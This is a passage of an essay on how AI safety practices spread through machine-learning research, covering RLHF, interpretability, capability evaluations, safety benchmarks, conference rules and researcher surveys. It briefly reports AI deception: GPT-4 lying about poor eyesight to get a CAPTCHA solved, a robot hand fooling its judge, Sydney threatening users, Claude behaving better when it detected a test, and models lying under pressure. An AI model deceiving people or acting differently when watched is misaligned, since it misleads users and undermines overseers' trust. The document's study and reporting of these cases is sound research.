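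Yudkowsky had predicted this kind of trouble. According to MIRI's transcript of the 2013 meeting, Amodei suggested an AI that explains its output and gets feedback from people. Yudkowsky said that an AI's idea of what people agree with would include "all the ways you fool humans". His answer to anyone who hoped to rely on human supervision was "You're doomed, it will manipulate you". OpenAI saw a harmless example in its 2017 experiments. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, where it appeared to the human judge to be holding it.

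Yudkowsky was less accurate when he assumed that nobody was working on how to teach an AI what people want. Several groups already were. In 2011 and 2012, researchers unconnected to MIRI published some of the studies that Paul Christiano and colleagues later built on. This supports Jacob Steinhardt's faith in ordinary incentives. But the people who made the idea practical were close to that conversation. Later in the meeting, Steinhardt urged MIRI to study how an AI could acquire goals that it doesn't yet know, a problem he had heard about from Christiano. Four years later, Christiano and Amodei published the RLHF paper.

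Incentives explain the spread of RLHF better than they explain where the modern version came from. They also haven't yet produced what Yudkowsky asked for. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to any broader idea of human values.

### Whether RLHF sped up AI

RLHF helped make chatbots worth paying for, and some people in AI safety think it therefore did more harm than good. In their view, the money it brought in drew more companies into a race and left less time for the harder problems of alignment.

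Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended the work he had done from 2017 to 2020. He thought researchers had to put a simple solution into practice before they could study how it fails. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to considered it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they weren't interested in the deeper problems with this approach. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* quotes him as calling the method a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on more challenging alignment problems. One of these is how to supervise an AI when people can't judge its work, perhaps by having two AIs debate in front of a person.

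Christiano also thought that others would soon have developed RLHF, and that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He thought avoiding RLHF might even be dangerous, because people would underestimate what AI systems could do, and progress would be more sudden once somebody made the systems easy to use.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic disagreed with Christiano, estimating that ChatGPT had brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI and attributing at least half of that to RLHF. The critic also said that Anthropic was the only company besides OpenAI with its own RLHF system, and that many of Anthropic's staff had come from OpenAI. But DeepMind had described a chatbot trained with human feedback two months before ChatGPT came out. Christiano replied that ChatGPT made such an impression because people hadn't noticed how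 good language models had become, and that they would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 appeared.

The two disagreed less than it first seemed. The critic had in mind total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year. $10 billion is 2% to 5% of that, and Christiano could accept an effect of that size. Christiano guessed that advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. The critic guessed eight to 16 weeks, partly because much of the new money would go directly into building more general AI. If half of that was due to RLHF, it brought advanced AI forward by one or two months. These are guesses by two people with strong views, and neither had data that could settle the question.

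They found something close to a test in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released in February 2023, which called itself Sydney and sometimes insulted and threatened users. The critic thought that Microsoft had trained it to imitate good conversations, without RLHF, and that the result was too badly behaved to sell. If so, imitation was a poor substitute for RLHF, and RLHF mattered a lot. But this argument relied on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney.

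How much credit or blame safety researchers deserve for RLHF depends largely on how soon other companies would have developed it without them. If it would have taken only a few more months, safety researchers did little to hasten AI, but they also did little to change how the field trains its models. Anyone who cites RLHF as proof that a few safety researchers can redirect machine learning has to accept that they may also have sped it up.

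### Interpretability

Interpretability had much less to offer a company in 2017, although MIRI's summary of the 2013 meeting lists it among the main disagreements. A large neural network stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, and a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers can therefore train a second network to describe the activity of many neurons as a much longer list of "features", only a few of which are active at any moment. They look at the texts that activate a feature, guess what it represents, and check the guess by turning the feature up or down. In May 2024 Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and its model Claude began to mention the bridge in almost every conversation.

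Chris Olah did the most to start this line of research. Like Yudkowsky, he has no university degree, but he worked at Google and OpenAI, and his clear, well-illustrated studies of how image-recognition networks work made him well known among machine-learning researchers. In 2017 he helped found *Distill*, an online journal for that kind of explanation, and he later co-founded Anthropic, where he leads the interpretability research. Holden Karnofsky had urged MIRI to earn respect in much the same way.

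The research then spread much as the theory predicts. Neel Nanda, who had worked with Olah at Anthropic, wrote free software for studying language models, supervised dozens of newcomers and went on to lead a team at Google DeepMind. ICML held a workshop on the subject in 2024, and NeurIPS held one in 2025. Steinhardt co-founded Transluce, a non-profit lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems.

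Olah's example is one of several explanations for the spread of interpretability. Regulators and customers had long wanted to know why a program refused somebody a loan, and the American military's research agency was paying for work on "explainable" AI by 2017. Yudkowsky told the 2013 meeting that he had once suggested to Bostrom, as a far-fetched example, that a bank's neural network might turn down black applicants by using information that correlates with race. He was surprised when something like it happened. Interpretability is also interesting in itself and produces publishable results, and Anthropic and charitable foundations have paid many people to work on it.

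Companies have started to use interpretability when they check a new model. For the September 2025 safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers looked for features that become active when the model detects signs that it is being tested. When they suppressed some of these features, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, so its good behaviour in ordinary tests had depended partly on detecting the test. The researchers could not have established this as directly by reading the model's answers.

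Interpretability methods are still far from reliable. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers reported that their best technique for tracing how a model reaches an answer gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the requests they tried. The same year, Nanda's team found that simpler methods were better than lists of features at detecting harmful requests, and moved much of its effort elsewhere. No leading developer requires an explanation of how a model works before releasing it. Interpretability has changed what some researchers work on much more than it has changed what companies release.

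### Tests for dangerous abilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could cause a disaster or help someone cause one. Testers might ask the model to correct mistakes in a procedure for growing a virus and compare its answers with those of experts. They might also give it a practice network to break into, or check whether beginners do better at a risky task with the model's help than without it.

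Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center. Before GPT-4's release in March 2023, a team there under Beth Barnes tested whether the model could copy itself to other computers and acquire money and other resources. It couldn't, but in one exercise it persuaded a worker on an odd-jobs website to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have poor eyesight. Barnes's team later became METR, an independent organisation. In May 2023, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic published a paper calling for such tests, and that November the British government set up an institute to carry them out.

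By 2026, leading developers routinely included the tests in the system cards they publish with their models. These reports usually cover biological and chemical weapons, hacking and the ability to do AI research. Under their safety policies, the companies use the results to help decide what precautions a model needs.

These tests support the theory better than RLHF does, because they take time and expert staff and don't make the model more useful. There is also some sign of a norm. When Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working at OpenAI, publicly called its handling of safety irresponsible, and a researcher at Anthropic also objected. xAI published a report the next month. The critics worked for its competitors, and xAI may have planned to publish anyway, but colleagues do react this way when somebody breaks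 a rule they take seriously.

It is harder to say that eminent researchers caused the change, because governments were involved almost from the start. Leading American companies promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models, and European and Californian rules on assessing catastrophic risks took effect in August 2025 and January 2026. A company that runs the tests can cite them if regulators or a court ask what it did. Also, only a handful of companies had to adopt the practice, so its spread is weak evidence of whether thousands of researchers would adopt one.

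### What safety scores measure

When a company reports that its new model is safer than the last one, the improvement may have come from safety work or simply from building a more capable model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting ordinary progress in AI as progress in safety.

The researchers first gave each of several dozen language models a single score for general ability. They converted each model's results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning to a common scale, then combined them using the weights that best captured the differences between models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation among the 26 chat models. They then ranked the models by general ability and by their results on a safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% would mean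 the rankings were identical.

They used two benchmarks for alignment. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public compare answers from two anonymous models. In MT-Bench, a language model grades the answers to 80 multi-part questions.

| Benchmark | Correlation with general ability | Correlation with computing power used in training |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |

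Benchmarks of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so these two alignment benchmarks were about as distinct from ability tests as ability tests are from each other. A developer could raise both scores just by training a bigger model. Zephyr's score on MT-Bench also improved when its developers removed the safety material.

Ren and colleagues found high correlations for many other safety benchmarks and concluded that researchers can't tell in advance which benchmarks will have them. They wanted anyone who publishes a safety benchmark to report its correlation. They also warned that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, because a useless test could also have a low correlation.

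Their results don't show that alignment work achieves nothing. The squared correlation, which measures how much of their variation two rankings share, is about 62% for MT-Bench but only 39% for Chatbot Arena. Training methods could explain part of the rest, though some of it is noise. Companies with the most computing power may also put the most effort into alignment, which would produce a correlation even if the effort worked. And if some dangers shrink as models become more capable, as Amodei suggested in 2013, we should expect a high correlation. Ren and colleagues could answer that researchers who want to improve safety should work on the dangers that don't shrink.

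Honesty seems to be one of these. In 2025 Ren and other researchers published MASK, a benchmark that first checks what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. Larger models knew more but weren't more honest. Many leading models that did well on older tests of truthfulness lied fairly often under pressure. The older tests had largely measured whether a model knew the right answer.

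Hendrycks and Mazeika, two of the people behind *Safetywashing*, had earlier suggested that researchers think about this before they publish. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposed that researchers writing safety papers fill in an "X-Risk Sheet", which analyses how their work affects the risk of a catastrophe that would permanently limit humanity's future. Hendrycks and Mazeika warned that naive attempts to make AI safer can backfire, and wanted researchers to aim for a better balance between safety and general capabilities. A method that makes models both safer and much more powerful might leave the world no better off.

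Authors wouldn't have to show that their paper prevents a particular disaster. Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that accidents in complex systems rarely have a single cause, so a paper can also help indirectly, for example by making a safety feature cheaper or by improving a field's attitude to safety. This is reasonable, but it makes the sheet easier to fill in, because almost any paper on AI can claim some indirect benefit. The InstructGPT paper could truthfully have claimed that its method reduced toxic answers, and few reviewers in early 2022 would have known to ask how the method might affect the pace of AI development.

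## What papers and conference rules show

Hendrycks and Mazeika hoped that researchers would voluntarily fill in their X-Risk Sheet for safety papers. NeurIPS had already gone further in 2020, when it required all authors to write about the wider effects of their work. Rules like this show what the field's institutions ask of researchers, but not what researchers choose to study, which is visible in their papers.

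Abeba Birhane and colleagues described what the field valued before that rule in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022). They examined 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, published in 2008–2009 and 2018–2019, and noted the strengths each paper claimed. The most common were performance, generalisation, quantitative evidence, efficiency, building on earlier work and novelty. Only 15 papers explained how the project met a need in society, and one discussed how it could do harm. Because these papers were highly cited, they give a fair idea of the example successful researchers were setting.

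### Counting safety papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University has made the widest count of AI safety research. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 safety-related articles between 2018 and 2023, and that the yearly number roughly quadrupled. Safety still made up only about 2% of AI research, because the rest of the field was growing too. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported the same share from earlier ETO data.

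ETO uses a broad definition of AI safety research. In *How we define AI safety tools*, it covers research on making AI systems do their job in real conditions "with minimal adverse side effects". This would include a paper on helping a car recognise road signs in fog, or one on reducing racial bias in credit scores. Research agendas usually don't count, so ETO would probably leave out the one MIRI published in 2014.

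*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a much narrower definition, counting only research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A language model classified 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by their titles and abstracts. It labelled 34 papers from 2020 as safety research, or 0.5% of that year's total. The share rose to 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025, when there were 1,282 safety papers.

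A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, covers only ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS but runs a year longer. It found nine safety papers in 2019 (0.3%) and 999 in 2026 (8.3%), not counting that year's NeurIPS, which had yet to take place. Its close agreement with Silva is weaker evidence than it appears, because both counts used nearly the same categories and versions of the same language model.

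*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a third count of conference papers, selected them partly by keyword and took a broader view of safety.

| Count | What it covers | What counts as safety | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI articles with English titles and abstracts, up to 2023 | Almost anything that helps AI work as intended without side effects | About 2% |
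| *Mind the Gap!* | 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | Alignment, but also robustness and verification of ordinary systems | 2.8% |
| Silva | Ten conferences, 2025 | Dangers from highly capable systems | 6.4% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | ICLR and ICML, 2026 | Nearly the same as Silva's | 8.3% |

The broadest definition gives the smallest share, probably mainly because ETO compares safety papers with all AI research, including thousands of articles that apply AI to crops or X-rays and don't appear at leading conferences. ETO's data also stop just before the jump in 2024.

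Two counts can also produce similar percentages from very different papers. Over all six years, Silva classed 3.1% of papers as safety, close to the 2.8% in *Mind the Gap!* But of the 1,882 papers that *Mind the Gap!* had called safety and Silva looked up, only 27% met the narrower definition. Another 31% were about the reliability of ordinary systems, 32% were general machine learning and 10% were ethics. Any single figure for "AI safety research" therefore depends mostly on the definition used.

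The rise itself is easier to trust, since it appears when the same definition is applied every year. The field's growth doesn't fully explain it either. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counted 1,206 papers at four leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 at five in 2024. Safety papers could therefore have multiplied tenfold without increasing their share of the total, but on the narrow definition their share rose a lot.

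### What the new papers study

Most of this growth is in work not closely related to the problem that worried MIRI. In Silva's count, 72% of the 2,182 safety papers are about interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults). Only 28 are mainly about controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found more papers on these four subjects, 101 out of 2,328, perhaps partly because it includes 2026. On either count, these subjects account for fewer than one in 500 of all papers at these conferences.

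Other researchers may also have been thinking about catastrophe. Each paper could have only one main subject, and someone may study interpretability because she fears deceptive AI. Companies also publish many of their tests for dangerous capabilities in their own reports. But the figures do show that a researcher can write a safety paper without taking up the most alarming questions.

Agent foundations, the theoretical work closest to MIRI's early research, fell from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Its share fell because other safety research grew. The number of agent foundations papers hardly changed, with about six in 2020 and eight in 2025.

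Much of the new work, such as studies of how to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous advice, wasn't possible until capable chatbots existed. The biggest jump came between 2023 and 2024, about as soon as researchers could have reacted to ChatGPT, written their papers and got them through review. It also followed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio's public warnings in 2023, so we can't tell from the dates alone whether researchers were responding to the technology or to the warnings.

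The authors' affiliations give a little evidence of how far the subject has spread. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* searched the papers for links to listed safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found them in five of the nine papers from 2019 and in 150 of the 954 it could check from 2026. The search missed roughly a tenth of the affiliations, but most of the growth clearly came from researchers outside the organised safety movement. ETO's *AI safety* tables, which use the broad definition, show Chinese output growing by 365% between 2019 and 2024 and American output by 66%. This also suggests that the subject has spread well beyond its original circle.

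This fits the theory of respected researchers, but it doesn't show that they caused it. Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, led 46 of the safety papers, the second most of any organisation. That is only 2% of the total, and the classifier was lenient in crediting papers to Mila. But the count leaves out Bengio's former students who now work elsewhere and anyone who changed subject after hearing him speak. A better test would compare whether past co-authors of eminent safety advocates moved into safety before similar researchers who had never worked with those advocates.

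Silva is more concerned about whom the growing field leaves out. About 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and none of the safety papers names Black communities. This is partly a result of the definition, which assigns most research on social bias to ethics. But papers that find safety measures harm speakers of African American English also describe the problem as one of ethics. Researchers who describe their work as safety may still disagree about whom it should protect.

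### Whether the safety community reaches other researchers

People can enter safety research without studying under an eminent professor. Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe a community that sustains itself through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They imagine a computer-science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers in her spare time. Donors such as the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, whose fund collapsed in 2022, paid for much of the community's expansion.

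A community like this can recruit successfully and still have little contact with other researchers. *Mind the Gap!* used co-authorship to measure one such division, between safety and ethics researchers. It found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields. Only 17% of pairs of researchers from different fields were within five co-authorship links of each other, compared with about 22% expected by chance.

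*Mind the Gap!* also stresses how few people connect the two sides. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. When the researchers shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the figure was still 53%, so most of this dependence comes from the shape of the network rather than a quarrel between the two groups.

None of this shows how separate safety researchers are from the rest of machine learning. Silva found that 97% of safety papers appeared at the main machine-learning and language conferences, and only 63 papers appeared at the three ethics conferences. So safety papers reach the places where other researchers publish and review, but the people who write them may not belong to the safety community that Ahmed and colleagues describe.

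Transformer gives reasons to think the separation is real. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, said that academics used to be as suspicious of the safety community as they might be of someone recruiting for a religion. She now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students. Researchers who study language complain that newcomers to interpretability don't engage with mainstream conferences and tend to reinvent existing methods. Hiring can also keep the groups apart, since it is quicker to take on someone you already know. Transformer has a stake in the subject, because its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also supports much of the safety community.

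### In defence of publishing quickly

Safety researchers reasonably reply that peer review is too slow for their subject. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. By then a company may have replaced the model a paper is about. Users would also want to hear about a dangerous fault in a model they use every day without waiting for peer review.

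Other machine-learning researchers also rely on preprints, and Adam Gleave of the safety organisation FAR.AI said that people have often seen a conference's big papers before it begins. But those researchers then submit many of their preprints to conferences, where strangers have to read them, and safety researchers can do the same.

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has asked safety researchers outside universities why they don't publish at machine-learning conferences. According to Transformer, they usually said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. Only the last reason has much to do with speed. We would expect the other two from an isolated community, and they are a problem for anyone who hopes to change other researchers' habits.

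Fast publication would be less worrying if other people regularly checked the results afterwards. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked for such checks in a pilot study of ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside team's attempt to break its central claim. A single person judged the papers, and with a sample of ten, the true share of alignment papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Navaie didn't examine a matching set of ordinary machine-learning papers, which may be no better.

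Navaie thinks that alignment research needs stricter standards than the rest of AI. A model that behaves well 99.9% of the time may still cause, in the remaining 0.1%, the disaster that the research was supposed to rule out. But a laboratory that adopts stricter standards when its rivals don't will publish more slowly than they do. Safety researchers therefore face the same collective action problem that they want the field of machine learning to solve.

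### The NeurIPS impact statements

The idea of making authors discuss harm came mainly from people worried about computing's present effects on society, not from the Friendly AI movement. In 2018 Brent Hecht, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, and his colleagues proposed that peer reviewers require such a discussion. Two years later NeurIPS adopted a version of this rule, under which authors had to describe the possible good and bad consequences of their work for society or say that the question didn't apply.

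*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers that the conference accepted. The average statement was 169 words long, and 10% of authors effectively declined to write one. The shortest statements said "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-3.

| Main subject of the paper | Declined to write a statement | Average length |
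|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 words |
| Optimisation | 24% | 118 words |
| Applications | 2% | 203 words |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 words |

This pattern is mostly sensible, since the effects of a medical program are easier to foresee than those of a theorem. But many general methods are later used in powerful systems, so authors who say the least about misuse aren't necessarily doing the safest work.

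Authors also tended to be optimistic. Ashurst and colleagues found an average of 4.6 words related to "positive" in each statement and 3.6 related to "negative". This measure is crude, because somebody who denies any negative effect still uses the word. But the result fits the incentives, since few people want to give reviewers a reason to reject their paper. Still, some authors thought hard about possible harms, and privacy, fairness, robustness and safety were common themes.

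*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara et al., 2021) calls the organisers' guidance limited and cites research in which authors were confused about how the statements would be assessed. On Bicchieri's account, a norm requires people to know what others expect of them, and many authors in 2020 apparently didn't.

### From statements to checklists

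NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021), written by the organisers of that year's programme, reports that authors had asked for more guidance and more flexibility. The new checklist had questions about limitations, code, data and research ethics, including whether authors had discussed possible negative effects on society. NeurIPS (2021) also published ethics guidelines on matters such as personal data and bias.

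The change made the rule less burdensome but also easier to satisfy. Discussion of harm didn't count towards the page limit in 2020 but did from 2021, although Beygelzimer and colleagues allowed an extra page and encouraged authors to use it for this. Under the NeurIPS instructions, answering "no" was generally not a reason for rejection. Ethics reviewers could comment on a paper, but only the programme chairs could reject it on ethical grounds, and only in extreme cases.

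Beygelzimer and colleagues had a good reason for such leniency. They told reviewers to reward candour because authors will stop admitting to risks if doing so gets their papers rejected. But the leniency also means that a researcher who never thinks about risk loses very little.

The main conferences have since settled on different rules. NeurIPS kept its checklist and now rejects submissions that leave it out. It also added a question about what safeguards authors have put in place when releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. ICML has required a short impact statement since 2024, but it lets authors use a default statement that their work has many potential consequences, none of which needs highlighting. ICLR encourages an ethics statement but doesn't require one. None of these conferences asks authors whether their paper might bring dangerous AI closer, which was the purpose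 of the X-Risk Sheet.

### Why the reproducibility checklist did better

An earlier checklist was more successful. By the late 2010s, many machine-learning researchers were frustrated that they couldn't reproduce one another's results. Joelle Pineau, a professor at McGill University who also led a Facebook AI laboratory, gave prominent talks on the problem. In 2019 she led a NeurIPS programme that asked authors to complete a reproducibility checklist and encouraged them to release their code. The share of accepted papers with code rose from about half in 2018 to about three-quarters in 2019.

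Pineau is one of the better examples of an eminent researcher helping to change what her colleagues do. Like Gregory Breit with the physics journals, she used her standing to help set up a rule rather than relying on admiration alone. She also had a much easier case to make than safety advocates do, because researchers already wanted other people's code, anyone could check whether a link to it worked, and authors who released theirs could expect more citations. Some of the increase in code sharing might have happened anyway, since the practice was already becoming more common.

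An impact statement has none of these advantages. Nobody can easily check whether an author has thought carefully about misuse, and those who benefit if she has are mostly strangers to her. A safety rule would probably spread better if it required something that colleagues can verify and use, such as the results of a standard test.

### GPT-2 and the norm of openness

OpenAI tried to start a different kind of norm in February 2019. It published a paper, co-written by Dario Amodei, about GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any piece of writing. But it released only a much smaller version of the model, because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI wasn't sure that the full model was dangerous enough to hold back, but it expected that researchers would eventually need norms about what to publish, and wanted to start the discussion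 early.

Many researchers reacted angrily. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science. Others suspected a publicity stunt, since newspapers were soon writing about an AI too dangerous to release. University researchers also complained that they couldn't test claims about a model they didn't have.

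OpenAI's example did influence at least one person. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had built his own copy and would publish it, then changed his mind after discussing it with OpenAI and others. But in August two graduates of Brown University released another copy, which took about $50,000 of computing to build. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

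The critics could say that the danger was imaginary, and OpenAI could say that the delay had given people time to prepare, but neither side can prove its claim from one model. The critics' anger is better evidence about the theory. OpenAI was already one of the most admired laboratories in the field, yet when it set an example of caution, other eminent researchers treated it as the one breaking the rules. Openness was the existing norm, and NeurIPS was strengthening it that same year by asking authors for their code. An example from a respected source may fail if it conflicts with what researchers already expect of one another.

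Companies later became much more secretive. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only as a service in 2020, and in 2023 it withheld even the size of GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. Other developers, including Meta, kept releasing models for anyone to download. Secrecy protects a company's profits, so it is weak evidence that anyone accepted the 2019 argument. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's reviewers checked research papers for anything unflattering, which suggests that secrecy can also keep findings about safety from being published.

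### What the rules changed

The organisers of NeurIPS introduced the impact statement when safety papers were 0.5% of the total and researchers disagreed about whether it was a good idea. The organisers were respected people who used their positions to set a rule before most of their colleagues had accepted it.

Writing the statements doesn't seem to have changed authors' opinions either. If it had made many of them care more about social harm, we might expect more of them to study it. In Silva's count, however, ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of the total from 2020 to 2025. Safety papers did increase sharply, but only after about three years and the arrival of ChatGPT. The statements may have had smaller effects that a count of papers would miss, such as a student deciding not to release a risky dataset.

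Most authors probably just complied, while a minority reflected seriously. The reproducibility programme changed behaviour more, because many researchers already wanted the changes it promoted. This suggests that conference rules work best when they turn an existing wish into a habit. It is hard to tell from their papers whether machine-learning researchers now have such a wish about safety, because someone may write about a subject only because it is fashionable or well funded.

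## Surveys of what AI researchers believe

Surveys are the simplest way to find out whether researchers want their field to be more careful. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, has surveyed authors from leading machine-learning conferences four times since 2016. Katja Grace, who wrote MIRI's case study of Szilard, leads the project. Her team emails every author whose address it can find and has kept nearly all the questions the same from one survey to the next.

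Two of the questions are about disaster. In one, respondents imagine that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% among five long-run results for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In the other, they give a single number, the chance that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

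| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Want more priority for safety research | Median chance of an "extremely bad" result | Median chance of extinction or disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 47% | 5% | Not asked |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 69% | 5% | 5% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | About 70% | 5% | 5% |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | – | – | 10% |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first survey, and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reported the same 5% for extremely bad results six years after that survey. The 70% for 2023 comes from a DailyAI news report. AI Impacts did not publish the December 2024 results until September 2026. The dashes mark two figures missing from Portfolio's Hungarian news report, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Grace's team excluded people it had invited by mistake,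 which left 1,580 replies to analyse.

### Which comparisons hold

The last two columns report answers to different questions. *ai impacts 2023 expert survey on progress in ai* gives an average chance of 9% for an extremely bad result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the average for extinction or disempowerment in the same survey was 16.2%. People probably give a smaller number when they have to divide the probability among five outcomes, and "disempowerment" covers futures in which everyone survives. The 18.3% that Portfolio reports for December 2024 is about double the 9% from 2023, mostly because the questions were worded differently. On the same question, the average rose by about two points, from 16.2%.

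The median for that question doubled from 5% to 10%, but a small shift in opinion could have caused this, because most people answer such questions with round numbers. If 51% of respondents say 5% or less and the rest say 10% or more, the median is at most 5%. If three respondents in every hundred move from the first group to the second, the median becomes at least 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported that in 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In December 2024 the figure was 51% across three versions of the extinction question, one of which already had a median of 10% in 2023.

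The pool of respondents also changed. Grace's team invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML to the first two surveys and from six conferences and journals to the next two. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote to answer critics, says the wider group gave similar answers about extinction. But even NeurIPS and ICML had far more authors in 2022 than in 2016, many of them new. If the newcomers arrived with different views, the share who want more safety research could have risen without anyone changing their mind, as Planck would have expected. Only surveying the same people again could show whether he was right.

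The column on priority has a subtler problem. Respondents say whether safety research should get more priority than it has at the time of the survey, and that baseline changes. By Silva's count, safety's share of conference papers tripled between 2020 and 2023. Someone who wanted more priority for safety in both years may have wanted a much higher level in 2023 than in 2020. Demand for safety research could therefore have risen even though the figure stayed near 70%.

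### Two other surveys before ChatGPT

Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors in the autumn of 2019, with a response rate of about 17%. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they reported that 68% wanted the field to prioritize AI safety more. They compared this with 47% in 2016, which other accounts round to 48%.

The comparison is a little loose because the surveys defined safety differently. Zhang and colleagues described it as making AI systems "more robust, more trustworthy", and better at doing what their operators intend, which hardly anybody opposes. AI Impacts defined it as research aimed mainly at reducing risks, including long-term risks to human existence. AI Impacts still got 69% with its own question in 2022, so the different wording probably doesn't explain much of the rise.

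Zhang's respondents also gave an extremely bad result a median chance of only 2%. Compared with the 2016 group, they wanted more safety research but thought disaster less likely. Many of them evidently took "safety" to mean reliable cars and medical programs, so 68% favoring more safety research is weak evidence of support for Friendly AI. A majority also thought that research institutions should review papers for possible harm before publishing them.

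In May and June 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the field closest to what became ChatGPT. They used answers from 327 researchers who had recently published at the field's main conferences, about 5% of those eligible. 36% of them agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This result can't be compared directly with the AI Impacts probabilities, because respondents were asked whether a catastrophe was plausible, not how likely it was. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand could reasonably agree or disagree.

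Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how their peers would answer, which is more useful for the theory. The guesses were sometimes far off. Only 17% believed that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in the field, but respondents expected 47% to believe it. Bicchieri described the same kind of mistake among Oregon landlords. Researchers could be equally wrong about one another's views on safety. If they are, a well-known person who speaks frankly could change a lot. The AI Impacts surveys can't settle whether researchers misjudge one another on safety, because they ask respondents only for their own views.

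### Before and after the warnings of 2023

Support for safety research rose from 47% to 68% between 2016 and 2019, and had reached only about 70% by October 2023. The best-known public warnings by eminent researchers came in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT. Neither ChatGPT nor the warnings can have caused most of that growth, because it happened before them.

This doesn't rule out the influence of eminent researchers. Stuart Russell had been speaking about alignment since 2014, and the 2016 survey included an excerpt from his argument. But nobody asked respondents why they wanted more, and those years also brought scandals over biased algorithms and fatal accidents with self-driving cars, which would make people keener on reliable systems.

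What people thought about the speed of progress moved later, and much more. Portfolio gives the year by which respondents expected an even chance of machines outdoing people at every task:

| Survey | Expected year |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 2042 |

Researchers' forecast dates moved most between the surveys before and after ChatGPT's release. Over the same interval, their median estimate of the chance of extinction didn't change. The warnings were about extinction, so if they had changed many minds by October 2023, that estimate should have risen. Researchers seem to have moved their dates earlier because they saw how good the technology was, without changing their view of the danger. The danger estimate rose at some point in the following 14 months. The rise may be a delayed response to the warnings or to the earlier dates, or it may reflect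 a different mix of respondents.

I would not put much weight on the dates themselves.

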